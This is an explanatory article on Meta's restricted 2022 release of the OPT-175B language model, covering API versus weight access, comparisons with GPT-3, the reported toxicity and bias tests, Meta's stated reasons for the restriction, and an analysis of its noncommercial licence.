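# Meta's restricted researcher access to the OPT-175B language model

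## Access to large language models before May 2022

On 3 May 2022 Meta announced OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers), a family of language models built to match GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model. Anyone could download the smaller models, but Meta restricted the weights of the largest, OPT-175B, to applicants it approved. In its research blog announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta AI offered the weights to academic researchers, to people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and to industry research laboratories around the world.

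Researchers in companies' laboratories could apply for access to OPT-175B, although short summaries tend to describe it as a model for academics. Meta also released the smaller models on two dates, which these summaries tend to merge into one. On 3 May it released seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and promised a model with 66 billion "soon". Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* reported on 23 June that this model could be downloaded, and Hugging Face (2022), a site that hosts models, added its copy a day later. An update to The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) gives the date as 23 May, probably a slip for 23 June. *OPT*, the technical report by Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), lists all the models up to 66 billion parameters as one release, although the largest came seven weeks after the others.

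### Parameters, weights and API access

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It does this with a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. The weights are the file that holds those numbers. The file for one large model, OPT-66B, came in eight pieces of about 15.3 gigabytes each, according to Weights & Biases. Anyone with the file and machines that can hold it can run, study and alter the model without its developer's help.

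With access through an API (application programming interface), the model stays on the developer's servers. The user sends text, the developer's machines run the model, and the user receives the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access, from most to least restricted: fully private models, plain API access, API access with fine-tuning, downloadable weights, and the release of weights, data and code without restrictions on use. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", since a developer can release the weights but keep the training code and data. As *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out, developers can also restrict who downloads a model, and Meta did so with OPT-175B.

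Researchers who study how a model arrives at an answer need to read its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a sentence. An ordinary API does not return them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models cannot support this kind of work. Even open weights are only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or the training code.

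Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, is a less clear case. When OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API, it advertised a form of fine-tuning that let users improve results by training on their own examples (OpenAI, 2020). Yet *Structured access*, a January 2022 paper on serving models from the cloud, still described fine-tuning of GPT-3 as something OpenAI planned. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* also classes the original GPT-3 API as one that allowed only queries, so the feature probably reached ordinary users late. The developer of an API decides what kinds of training it supports, whereas a researcher with the weights can retrain any part of the model by any method, as far as the licence and hardware permit.

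An experiment on a model means little if nobody can repeat it on the same model, and experiments run through APIs have been hard to repeat because providers can change or withdraw models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The original GPT-3 models are no longer available. OpenAI set their withdrawal for 4 January 2024 and announced that it would automatically switch applications calling the base models to newer ones. A script written for "davinci", the largest GPT-3 model, would therefore keep running after that date but return text from a different model. A saved copy of the weights does not change, although Michaelov and colleagues warn that differences in hardware and software can still affect results.

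Meta's own researchers had met these problems as API customers. To compare their models with GPT-3 in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) had to guess which model size each API name referred to, because OpenAI had not published it. They also failed to reproduce GPT-3's published results on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, and learned only through personal correspondence that OpenAI had used a different procedure. When OPT-175B beat davinci at recognising hate speech, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the API might be adding safety controls to the original model. Michaelov and colleagues, by contrast, give the original GPT-3 as an example of a model hosted without such additions, and researchers with only API access could not determine which account was correct.

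An advantage of API access is that the developer can log users, limit how much they generate and cut off those who misuse the model. The developer can do little of this once a user has downloaded the weights. How much API access restricts research also depends partly on the interface the developer builds. *Structured access* suggested that outside researchers could upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results, or that an interface could give deeper access to approved researchers who promised not to share anything that would help others copy the model. In early 2022 these were ideas for future interfaces.

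### What outsiders could use in early 2022

GPT-3 was the model most researchers outside the large laboratories wanted to study, but OpenAI offered it only through its API. In 2020, OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the models. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have benefited from the weights, whereas an API would also reach small businesses. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily with an API, because it could adjust access if an application turned out to be harmful, which it could not do after an open release.

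The cost argument has some force for universities too, because a model of this size does not run on ordinary computers. But it supports offering an API, and does not explain why a laboratory that has the machines should not get the weights. The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold them even from such a laboratory, because a company can close an API user's account but cannot take back weights it has released. With its plan for OPT-175B, Meta was in effect betting that choosing who received the weights could replace some of that control.

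Access to GPT-3 began as a private beta, and any application built on the model had to pass a review before it could go live. OpenAI also ran an academic access programme, which by September 2020 had tens of thousands of applicants and places for what it called a very limited number of researchers. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once (OpenAI, 2021). By the time Meta announced OPT, a researcher in one of those countries could query GPT-3 with little trouble but had difficulty getting access to the model's internals.

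Those who wanted weights could get only much smaller models. The largest was GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that used donated computing power. It became free to download on 9 February 2022 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use (EleutherAI, 2022). It averaged 49.3% on a set of common language tests, compared with 54.0% for davinci, and 29.0% on questions of factual knowledge, compared with 33.4%. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) counted only a handful of earlier public models of the same general type larger than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. These had between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the code released with one did not work.

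Meta had released large language models for research use before OPT-175B. In December 2021, Artetxe and colleagues at the company released dense models, which use all their parameters on every word, with up to 13 billion parameters. They also released sparse models, which send each word through only a small part of the network, with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The common statement that no model above 100 billion parameters was open before OPT is therefore true only of dense models. However, the largest sparse model was no substitute for GPT-3. Artetxe and colleagues estimated that training it took about a twentieth of the computation used for GPT-3, and they treated a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters as its equivalent in computation.

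Zhang and colleagues name five efforts to build other dense models with more than 100 billion parameters, including DeepMind's Gopher, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA. They report that outsiders could use such models only through paid APIs, if at all. BigScience, an international research workshop, was still training a large multilingual model that it intended to publish.

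The largest dense model with publicly available weights had 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size. How much this held research back was open to dispute. Black and colleagues argued that many of the most interesting abilities appear only above a certain size, so nobody can study them in smaller models. They also thought that keeping weights private did not prevent enough misuse to justify the limits it placed on outside researchers. Zhang and colleagues also wanted researchers to have access to full-scale models, but noted evidence that sudden jumps in ability can occur far below 175 billion parameters. If so, much of the research could be done on models that anyone could download.

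### OPT-175B as a copy of GPT-3

Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3 rather than improve on it. The model has the same number of parameters and layers (96) as GPT-3, and its developers took most of their training settings from OpenAI's published description. Meta trained it on different text, combining existing public collections of books, news, web pages and Reddit comments, mostly in English.

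Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tasks, using the prompts OpenAI had used for GPT-3. In the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains no worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks. It was weaker on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and on MultiRC, a test of reading comprehension. (Their paper says OPT was weaker on three tasks but names only these two, and its counts add up to 16 only if two is right.) On three more tasks, the performance of both model families changed erratically as model size increased, probably because the test sets were small; one had just 56 examples. OPT did better on the remaining task, though the researchers doubted the GPT-3 figure used for comparison.

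How OPT compares with GPT-3 is less clear when the prompt includes worked examples. The text of the OPT paper describes the two model families as similar on average, but according to a chart caption in the same paper, OPT lags behind. Some of the difference may come from how the models were evaluated. Even through OpenAI's API, Meta's team could not reproduce GPT-3's published MultiRC result, which suggests that OpenAI had set up the test differently.

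Despite its parity on these tasks, OPT-175B handled direct instructions badly, tending to respond with a dialogue that began with the instruction. It also repeated itself and got stuck in loops. It produced toxic text more often than davinci or PaLM did. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, it scored 69.5 against davinci's 67.2, where a higher score means more bias. It was better than davinci at detecting hate speech. Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated Reddit comments in the training text made the model both better at recognising such language and more likely to produce it. They judged the technology premature for commercial deployment.

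OpenAI listed the Instruct Series, versions of GPT-3 that follow instructions better, among its 2021 improvements to the API. OPT-175B was a counterpart to the GPT-3 of 2020, so researchers who obtained it received a model less capable in everyday use than what paying API customers already had. This mattered less for studying how a large model works inside, since researchers had been unable to inspect even the basic model.

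This section describes the situation in 2022. Current models are far more capable than OPT-175B, and anyone can download the weights of some, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as examples of open-weight release.

### Timeline

- **5 November 2021:** Meta starts the training run of OPT-175B.
- **18 November 2021:** OpenAI drops the waiting list for the GPT-3 API.
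- **December 2021:** Meta researchers publish their dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse models of up to 1.1 trillion.
- **6 January 2022:** The training run ends.
- **9 February 2022:** EleutherAI puts the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B online.
- **3 May 2022:** Meta announces OPT, releases the models of up to 30 billion parameters and invites requests for OPT-175B.
- **23 June 2022:** OPT-66B becomes available for download without a request.
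- **26 July 2022:** Meta publishes a progress report, Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), in which it puts the number of approved recipients at 668 entities in 49 countries.

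## What Meta released openly, what it restricted, and its reasons

Meta published nearly everything about OPT except the weights of the largest model, which it gave only to approved applicants, and the training text, which it did not distribute. The table lists each item and the condition for outsiders to get it (M stands for million parameters, B for billion).

| Item | Contents | Condition of access | Available from |
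|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Test results, a datasheet describing the training data, a model card describing OPT-175B | Open | 3 May 2022 |
| metaseq | Code for training and running the models | Open, on GitHub | 3 May 2022 |
| Logbook | Day-to-day record of OPT-175B's training, 114 pages | Open, on GitHub | 3 May 2022 |
| Models of 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B and 30B | Weights | Open download, noncommercial licence | 3 May 2022 |
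| OPT-66B | Weights | Open download, noncommercial licence | 23 June 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Weights | On request, if Meta approved; noncommercial licence | Requests from 3 May 2022 |
| Assembled training data | About 180 billion tokens, 800 gigabytes of text | Not distributed | Never announced |

A noncommercial licence covered every model, large or small. What set OPT-175B apart was the request.

Zhang and colleagues added OPT-66B to the open models in a 21 June revision of their paper. Meta AI had promised this model from the start, so the delay was probably due more to finishing it than to checking whether it was safe to publish.

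### Study of harms by outsiders

Meta said it shared the weights partly because people without direct access to a large model can do little to detect or reduce the harm it might cause, which leaves that work to the few organisations that can afford such a model. Meta also wanted researchers to measure harms on a "common, shared model" and hoped that more people would then have a say in the ethics of the technology.

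The need to test remedies for toxic output is a good argument for releasing weights. Many of these remedies involve retraining the model or changing how it selects words, which requires the weights or an API with unusually broad access. Zhang and colleagues cite thirteen papers on reducing toxicity and bias but applied none of the methods, because they wanted a replica of GPT-3. Approved researchers therefore received a model without these mitigations, which is less pleasant to use than a filtered one but better for studying the sources of harm.

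However, the argument does not help Meta decide whom to leave out. If the aim is to include more people, each qualified researcher who has to wait for approval or fails to get it is a loss.

### Reproducibility without the training data

Meta also wanted research on large models to be reproducible. Repeating an experiment on OPT-175B requires little more than the weights and hardware. But if an approved laboratory published a surprising result, researchers who doubted it also needed approval before they could check it. Anyone with the necessary hardware could check a result on OPT-66B without approval.

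Building the model again from scratch also requires the training text. The datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset came about, includes a question on whether Meta would distribute the data to third parties. Zhang and colleagues answered "Not at this time." They had assembled about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from five existing collections:

- BookCorpus, with more than 10,000 unpublished books;
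- CC-Stories, a selection of web pages written in the style of stories;
- eight parts of the Pile, a large public collection, including patents, film subtitles, Wikipedia and mathematics problems;
- a dataset of Reddit comments;
- English news articles that a web crawler had gathered between September 2016 and September 2021.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the raw collections are public. But a group that wanted the same corpus would have to select, clean and deduplicate the text again, and small differences at each step would produce a different one.

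This affects even researchers who have the weights. When OPT-175B answers a test question correctly, they cannot easily find out whether the question and its answer were in the training text. They would also struggle to check whether the Reddit comments made the model more toxic, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. The direct test would be to train one model with the comments and one without. Small models might be enough, but researchers would still need the assembled corpus. Michaelov and colleagues had such questions in mind when they argued that open weights are only sometimes enough for science.

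### What the logbook added

The logbook gave anyone who wanted to train a similar model information that papers usually leave out. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The hardware failed so often that the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and swapped out more than 100 machines over two months.

Training was also unstable. At times the model's prediction error rose sharply instead of falling. The team would then return to an earlier saved copy, lower the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the parameters) and resume training. The developers therefore partly improvised OPT-175B's learning rate, and nobody could have reconstructed it from the planned schedule.

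Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, estimates how much time the interruptions took. The training required 4.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and Meta reported a speed of 147 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, 992 GPUs would finish in about 34 days, but the run lasted 63 calendar days. Lockwood concludes that the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. The range reflects uncertainty over the number of GPUs and the length of the run, which Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has given as 56 days. The calculation assumes full speed throughout, so it counts slow running as downtime and may somewhat overstate the interruptions. Still, a group that planned such a run from the published speed alone would have reserved its machines for little more than half the time it needed.

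Readers cannot tell from the logbook which of the team's repairs were necessary. They can see that the team lowered the learning rate and that training recovered, but not whether a smaller change would have worked. Testing that would have meant repeating much of the run, which Zhang and colleagues think is why other developers leave out details of such repairs.

Meta may also have edited the main logbook before publishing it. Lockwood noticed that some tools have "cloud" in their names there but "azure", the name of Microsoft's cloud service, in a separate log for the smaller models.

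Meta was not the first to publish a record of this kind. *ML Engineering* (2024), a handbook on training large models, lists public logbooks, including BigScience's notes on experiments with a 108-billion-parameter model in 2021. It also lists records for two large models from 2022, BigScience's BLOOM and the Chinese GLM-130B. Meta's is the only entry for those two years from a large technology company.

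The metaseq code complements the logbook. Zhang and colleagues call the code the final source of truth for many details missing from their paper. At the time, they knew of no other open-source code that could train a GPT-type model the size of OPT-175B on NVIDIA GPUs without pipeline parallelism, a technique that places successive layers of a model on different machines. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, uses the OPT-175B code as its example of how to test a training program before starting a long and expensive run.

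Meta made the code and the logbook public from the first day. Much of the release's benefit to reproducibility, at least for people who build models, therefore did not depend on the request form.

### The carbon argument

Zhang and colleagues also say they shared the weights so that other groups would not have to spend the energy to train a similar model. They estimate that training OPT-175B emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with estimates of 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for DeepMind's Gopher. Meta's claim that OPT-175B had one seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint comes from these estimates.

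The 75 tons cover only the final training run. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues put their total at roughly twice as much, about 150 tons, once they include trial runs, the smaller models and downtime. That total shouldn't be compared with GPT-3's 500 tons without knowing whether the 500 includes the same things, and Zhang and colleagues warn that nobody has standardised the accounting. The one-seventh figure is a rough comparison of two training runs, and it leaves out the energy used to run the models afterwards.

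How much energy the release saved depends on how many groups would otherwise have trained a model of this size. There cannot have been many, given the machines and staff described in the logbook. The paper credits ten people with training and monitoring OPT-175B. Groups that could train such a model often wanted a different one, as BigScience did with its multilingual model. Meta also published efficient training code, which lowers the emissions from training each new model but may encourage people to train more of them.

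The carbon saving, whatever its size, could only grow as more people got the weights, so the carbon argument supports an open download of OPT-175B at least as well as it supports a restricted one.

### Meta's reasons for the restriction

Meta said much less about why it limited access, and its explanation changed from one text to the next. In the announcement, Meta AI wrote that it chose a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and to focus on research. Zhang and colleagues wanted the research community to measure the limitations of large language models before broader commercial deployment. In July, Meta AI described a plan to expand access gradually, so that it could work out the risks and appropriate uses with researchers before considering anything beyond research.

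Wanting to measure limitations before commercial deployment is a reason to forbid commercial use, which the licence already did for every model in the family. That reason does little to justify the request form, because a university group that downloads the weights without requesting access has not deployed a product.

Preventing misuse is a better reason for choosing who gets the weights, because someone planning fraud or propaganda is unlikely to respect a licence. The strength of this reason is hard to judge, though, because Meta published no estimate of what such a person could do with OPT-175B that they could not do with OPT-66B, which anyone could download, or with GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

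Expanding access gradually is reasonable in itself. It lets a developer stop handing out copies if early recipients find something alarming, although the copies already handed out stay in circulation.

### The safety tests

Zhang and colleagues ran a series of safety tests that mainly compared OPT-175B with GPT-3's davinci. These tests are the closest thing in the release to evidence supporting caution.

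Meta's researchers measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of harmless and offensive sentence openings. They drew 10,000 openings at random and had the model continue each one 25 times, with 20 tokens per continuation. They then averaged the probability that a continuation was toxic, separately for milder and more toxic openings. OPT-175B proved more toxic than davinci and PaLM on this test. The result appears only as a chart, so the size of the gap is hard to state, but all three models became more toxic as the openings did. Because the continuations are so short, the test measures how readily a model produces abusive text, but not how it behaves over a long conversation.

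Meta's researchers measured social bias with two tests, which led to different conclusions. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the more stereotyped sentence more probable, so 50 would mean no preference. OPT-175B scored 69.5, only slightly worse than davinci's 67.2.

StereoSet measures bias with regard to profession, gender, religion and race, and it also checks that a model is not avoiding stereotypes simply by being bad at language. It gives each model a language score (LMS), which is ideally 100, and a stereotype score (SS), which is ideally 50, and combines them as follows:

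ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

OPT-175B had a language score of 74.8 and a stereotype score of 59.9, for an overall score of 60.0. Davinci had 77.6 and 60.8, for an overall score of 60.8. Davinci's overall score is higher only because of its better language score, since OPT-175B did very slightly better on stereotypes. The differences are small and favor different models, so it is fair to call the two about equally biased.

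OPT-175B did less well on the dialogue tests. SaferDialogues measures how well a model recovers after it has said something unsafe, for instance by apologising. OPT-175B's replies overlapped with human-written ones about as much as those of Reddit 2.7B, an older dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters (0.141 against 0.140). Two versions of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot scored higher, at 0.161 and 0.160. The Safety Bench Unit Tests score how unsafe a model's answers are at four levels of sensitivity, from safe topics to deliberate provocation. Lower scores are better.

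| Model | Safe | Realistic | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit 2.7B | 0.300 | 0.261 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| BlenderBot 1 | 0.028 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.194 |
| R2C2 BlenderBot | 0.022 | 0.133 | 0.289 | 0.222 |
| OPT-175B | 0.033 | 0.261 | 0.567 | 0.283 |

Zhang and colleagues describe OPT-175B as similar to Reddit 2.7B and only marginally better in the safe and adversarial settings. But they report a much wider gap there, 0.033 against 0.300 on safe topics, so either the wording or one of the numbers is wrong. In the unsafe setting, OPT-175B performed worst of the four models.

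Both BlenderBots had received further training on curated conversations, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to use OPT-175B for dialogue should give it the same kind of training. OPT-175B is about 65 times the size of Reddit 2.7B, and size alone had not made it reliably safer. Outsiders can do this training if they have the weights, so these results also support sharing the model.

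The tests alone give limited support to the judgement that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". Zhang and colleagues set no pass mark, and on most measures OPT-175B was close to a model that OpenAI was already selling. They also had other grounds. Developers were training models on as much text as possible with little selection, the field lacked consistent ways of evaluating the results, the model stated falsehoods, and it was trivial to find prompts that set off toxic output. These are sensible reasons not to build products on OPT-175B. But Zhang and colleagues were judging large language models in general, and nearly all of their reasons apply to OPT-66B too.

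### The line between 66 and 175 billion parameters

The paper does not compare the dangers of OPT-175B with those of OPT-66B, the next largest model. If OPT-175B had been markedly more dangerous, that would have been a reason to treat it differently. Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluated all the released models at varying scales, but the only OPT model for which they report safety results, including toxicity and bias scores, is OPT-175B, which they compare with other developers' models and older chatbots.

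The model card, a standard summary of a model's intended uses and limitations, does not explain the size cutoff for open release. It names researchers as the intended users and rules out production use. It lists bias, safety problems, repetitive text and invented facts as limitations, but does not tie any risk to a number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues note in the card that other large language models share these limitations. Their section on release considerations is no more specific about the cutoff, though they argue in it that researchers need to examine a wider range of sizes.

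The Hugging Face page for OPT-66B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, includes the developers' statement that they built the whole OPT family to enable reproducible and responsible research at scale and to bring more voices into the discussion. Meta gave the same reasons for sharing OPT-175B, even though it restricted access to that model.

Meta may have set the cutoff for open release below OPT-175B because that model was the counterpart of the largest GPT-3 model, whose weights OpenAI had not released. This is a guess, since Meta never explained the choice. Outsiders could at least have looked for a difference between OPT-66B and OPT-175B by running the same tests on OPT-66B and comparing the scores with those published for OPT-175B.

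### The guidance Meta cited

Meta said it followed two published documents in deciding how to release OPT. One is the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. Y-Lan Boureau of Facebook AI Research had commented on the white paper before publication and later advised the OPT team on responsible conduct.

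Zhang and colleagues refer specifically to the Partnership on AI's recommendations for individual researchers, which are about disclosure. The Partnership asks researchers to state what their work contributes and why they did it, consider its consequences, and report how much computing power it took. Meta's logbook goes far beyond what the white paper recommends on computing power.

The OPT-175B paper is weaker on consequences. The Partnership on AI advises researchers to avoid generic warnings by concentrating on what their own work newly makes possible. OPT-175B could do little that GPT-3 could not, but its release would newly let outsiders hold the weights of such a model. Zhang and colleagues discuss the benefits of that but hardly the dangers.

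The white paper also contains the start of an argument for restriction that Meta could have used. One reason the Partnership on AI gives for reporting computing power is that it indicates how hard it would be for malicious people to train a similar model. Meta's figures suggest it would be very hard, requiring 992 GPUs for two months and a team to keep them running. Anyone who obtains the weights can skip that training, which avoids its environmental impact and helps underfunded universities but would also help a propaganda office.

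The Partnership on AI mentions vetting in its white paper's advice to conferences and journals. If reviewers find a paper too risky to publish as it stands, the publisher might remove parts of it, release it in stages, or give the code only to vetted people. Meta instead published its code in full and vetted those who wanted the weights. The Partnership generally advises researchers to publish most work as widely as possible and hold something back only in the rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits. Meta did not explain why OPT-175B was such a case and OPT-66B was not.

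The other document is *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Meta AI cited section 3.4, on how an organisation should govern its AI systems. The section covers monitoring, ways for users to appeal against wrong results, written policies, documentation and clear responsibility, but not whether to publish a model's weights. NIST issued the guidance in March 2022, two months after OPT-175B's training ended, so it could have influenced only the documentation and the release.

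Meta partly followed the advice on documentation. Schwartz and colleagues favour standard templates with contact details, and the OPT paper includes the datasheet and a model card with the addresses of three developers. The datasheet is careless in places. In one section Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the documents relate to people, but in the next they answer "No" to the same question and mark the questions about notice and consent as not applicable.

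The release does not fit other parts of the NIST guidance well. Schwartz and colleagues want organisations to monitor their systems for bias once they are in use, which a developer cannot do when the model runs on someone else's machines. They also advise against leaving impact assessments entirely to the people who built the system. The OPT paper credits three people with the responsible-AI evaluations, and two of them, Punit Singh Koura and Stephen Roller, had also helped train OPT-175B. Zhang and colleagues do thank Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, among others, for discussions on responsible release, but do not report what advice they received.

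Meta could therefore cite both documents to support its openness about the training, but neither contained guidance on who should receive the weights of a large model. In July 2022 Meta AI wrote that it was working with the Partnership on AI and other organisations to help set industry-wide norms on when and how to release such models.

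## What the licence allowed and prohibited

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) applied to everyone who obtained OPT weights from Meta, whether by download or by request. Although the agreement was named after the largest model, Meta AI said in its announcement that it covered all the pretrained models. The smaller models were therefore open to download but not open source in the usual sense, because open-source licences allow people to use software for any purpose, including business. People disagreed about whether a release on these terms should be called "open".

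### The wrong licence on Hugging Face

For a few days in May 2022, Hugging Face advertised OPT-30B under much looser terms than Meta's. Its copy of the model went online on 11 May, and the model's page soon carried a tag for the MIT licence, an open-source licence that permits commercial use. The tag was still there on 12 May, when a staff member with the username ArthurZ edited the page in *Update README.md* (2022). In a forum thread, *Facebook/opt-30b license*, a user pointed out that Meta's repository had a custom noncommercial licence and wondered whether Hugging Face had trained its own weights. The reply was that these were Meta's public weights and that Hugging Face had just updated the licences.

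Hugging Face made the correction on 16 May, adding Meta's licence file and changing the tag to "other". A second staff member, lysandre, marked the model as noncommercial in *Set commercial attribute to False* (2022). The page for the 125-million-parameter model got a licence update the same day. The mistake may have come from the code, since most of metaseq is under the MIT licence.

A company that downloaded OPT-30B in those days probably gained no right to sell products built on it, because only Meta could grant that right. The company could still have argued that it acted in good faith, because the page was in Meta's section of the site.

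### The main clauses

| Clause | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Grant | The licensee may copy, distribute and adapt the software, free of charge, solely for its own noncommercial research |
| 2(a) | Banned purposes | Commercial or production use; military purposes or "the service of nuclear technology"; surveillance, including research on it; biometric processing; infringing other people's rights; breaking the law, including privacy law and US embargoes |
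| 2(b)–(d) | Other bans | The licensee may not remove copyright notices, get round security or usage restrictions, or impose conflicting terms |
| 3 | Attribution | Every copy or derivative that the licensee distributes must come with the licence and a set copyright notice |
| 5 | High-risk uses | The licensee bears the risk where a fault could cause serious injury, discrimination, loss of privacy or severe damage |
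| 6 | Indemnity | The licensee covers Meta's losses and legal fees from claims over the licensee's use or results |
| 7 | Termination | The licence ends automatically on any breach, and Meta can end it at any time on notice |

The bans in clause 2(a) apply to the software, to anything derived from it and to "any data produced by the Software". A licensee therefore cannot avoid them by keeping the model in a research laboratory and giving the sales department only the text it generates. Clause 2 also forbids licensees to "permit, assist or cause" anyone else to do what is banned.

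The licence does not define what counts as noncommercial research or where production begins. Zhang and colleagues give some guidance in the model card, which rules out "production use or real-world deployments". The card may be binding, because the grant depends on the licensee complying with the "Documentation", which includes any written information Meta provides about the software.

The surveillance ban is the broadest because it expressly covers research. On a plain reading, it prohibits a researcher from testing how well OPT-175B could sift private messages for a police force, even if the aim is to warn the public. What counts as surveillance is also unclear. In July 2022 Meta AI listed moderating online platforms among the tasks applicants wanted to work on, and moderation usually involves reading what people post.

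The licence allows high-risk uses if the licensee puts safeguards in place to keep people safe when the model fails. The requirement to indemnify Meta may have worried universities more. It covers claims arising from "any results or data" as well as from use of the model, and Meta can choose to take sole control of the defence. A research group that published offensive output about a real person could have to pay for a legal defence that Meta controlled.

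The termination terms are equally one-sided. A licensee who shares a file without the copyright notice loses the licence immediately, perhaps without noticing. Meta can also withdraw the licence without giving a reason, even if the licensee has done nothing wrong. This was a real but unlikely risk for a doctoral student planning three years of experiments on one model.

### Redistribution and the missing approval clause

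Clause 1(a) lets a licensee distribute the software for its own noncommercial research, but it also makes the licence personal and forbids the licensee to transfer or sublicense it. It is therefore unclear what someone who receives a copy from a licensee may do with the software.

Perhaps the recipient gets permission directly from Meta, so the person sharing the file would not need to sublicense anything. Clause 3 requires a copy of the licence to go with every copy of the software, and anyone who uses the software accepts the licence by doing so. But the contract covers software "made available by Meta", and this copy came from another licensee. On a narrower reading, licensees may share copies only as far as their own project requires, and each recipient needs separate permission from Meta. The right to distribute would then be of little use, since recipients could not lawfully run what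 they received.

Some users acted on the broader reading. In October 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize, a research contest about tasks on which larger models do worse, put its own copy of OPT-30B on Hugging Face with a licence file attached. The legal question hardly mattered in this case, because anyone could already download OPT-30B under the same terms.

The OPT-175B licence does not mention an application, approval or screening. If the licence is read broadly, an approved researcher could lawfully give the weights to any noncommercial researcher, including one whom Meta had turned down. Meta used the same licence for two kinds of release and did not include the approval requirement that distinguished them.

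It is unclear whether approved applicants separately accepted such a condition. Meta AI's July account describes a request form, a manual check and a download link, but mentions no further terms. Clause 11 makes the licence and its documentation the entire agreement on the subject, which suggests that Meta did not rely on a second contract. However, this wording is standard, and clause 6 allows for other written agreements about indemnities. Meta could also have added a condition without a second contract, because an instruction sent with the link not to share the weights would arguably have counted as documentation.

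### Six cases

A university group that wants to measure bias in OPT-175B runs the least risk of breaching the licence. Clause 1(a) covers the experiments and any retraining they require, and nothing in clause 2 prevents the group from publishing its scores. The group needs more care if it also publishes thousands of the model's sentences as a dataset, because releasing them under a licence that allows commercial use would permit others to do what clause 2(a) forbids. It is also less clear that the study is allowed if a company pays for it to decide whether to build a product, since the contract does not specify whether the group's purpose or the company's counts.

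A start-up that built a prototype with OPT-175B would almost certainly breach clause 2(a)(i), which bans "any" commercial purpose, even if the prototype had no customers and earned nothing. Companies were not excluded from access, since Meta invited industry laboratories to apply. If the start-up's engineers used the model to test a general question about language models and published the answer, they could reasonably call that noncommercial research. It is less clear whether they could later use what they learned to design a product around another model. They would no longer be using OPT, but a strict reader might say that the experiments had a commercial purpose from the start.

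The word "production" is hard to apply even to free services. Alpa's *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation* was a public website where anyone could have the model continue a text. Alpa, a project that develops software for running large models, used machines from sponsors including a laboratory at UC Berkeley and warned that the service had no safety measures. The site demonstrated research software, which supports calling it research, but it was also a working service for the general public, which looks much like the real-world deployment that the model card rules out. Meta is not known to have objected.

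Whether a defence laboratory may use OPT-175B depends on what it evaluates and why. Clause 2(a)(ii) bans use for military purposes but does not exclude researchers who work for the military, and Meta's invitation extended to people in government. Testing whether the model can summarise intelligence reports for officers is a military purpose. Testing how an enemy might use it for propaganda probably is too, although the work is defensive. There is only a weak argument that the military ban covers operations alone because, unlike the surveillance ban, it does not mention research. The licence permits only research, so a military ban that exempted research would add almost nothing. A study of gender bias by the same laboratory, published for everyone, is harder to classify. The licence's nuclear wording is not limited to weapons and could also prohibit a civilian project on reactor safety.

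A licensee that trains a commercial product on text generated by OPT clearly breaks clause 2(a), even if the product contains none of OPT's weights, because it puts data produced by the software to commercial use. The position is less certain for a second company that finds the text in a public dataset and has never accepted the licence. A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, so Meta would have to show that it held some other right in the machine-generated text. Meta might have a better claim against the licensee who published the dataset.

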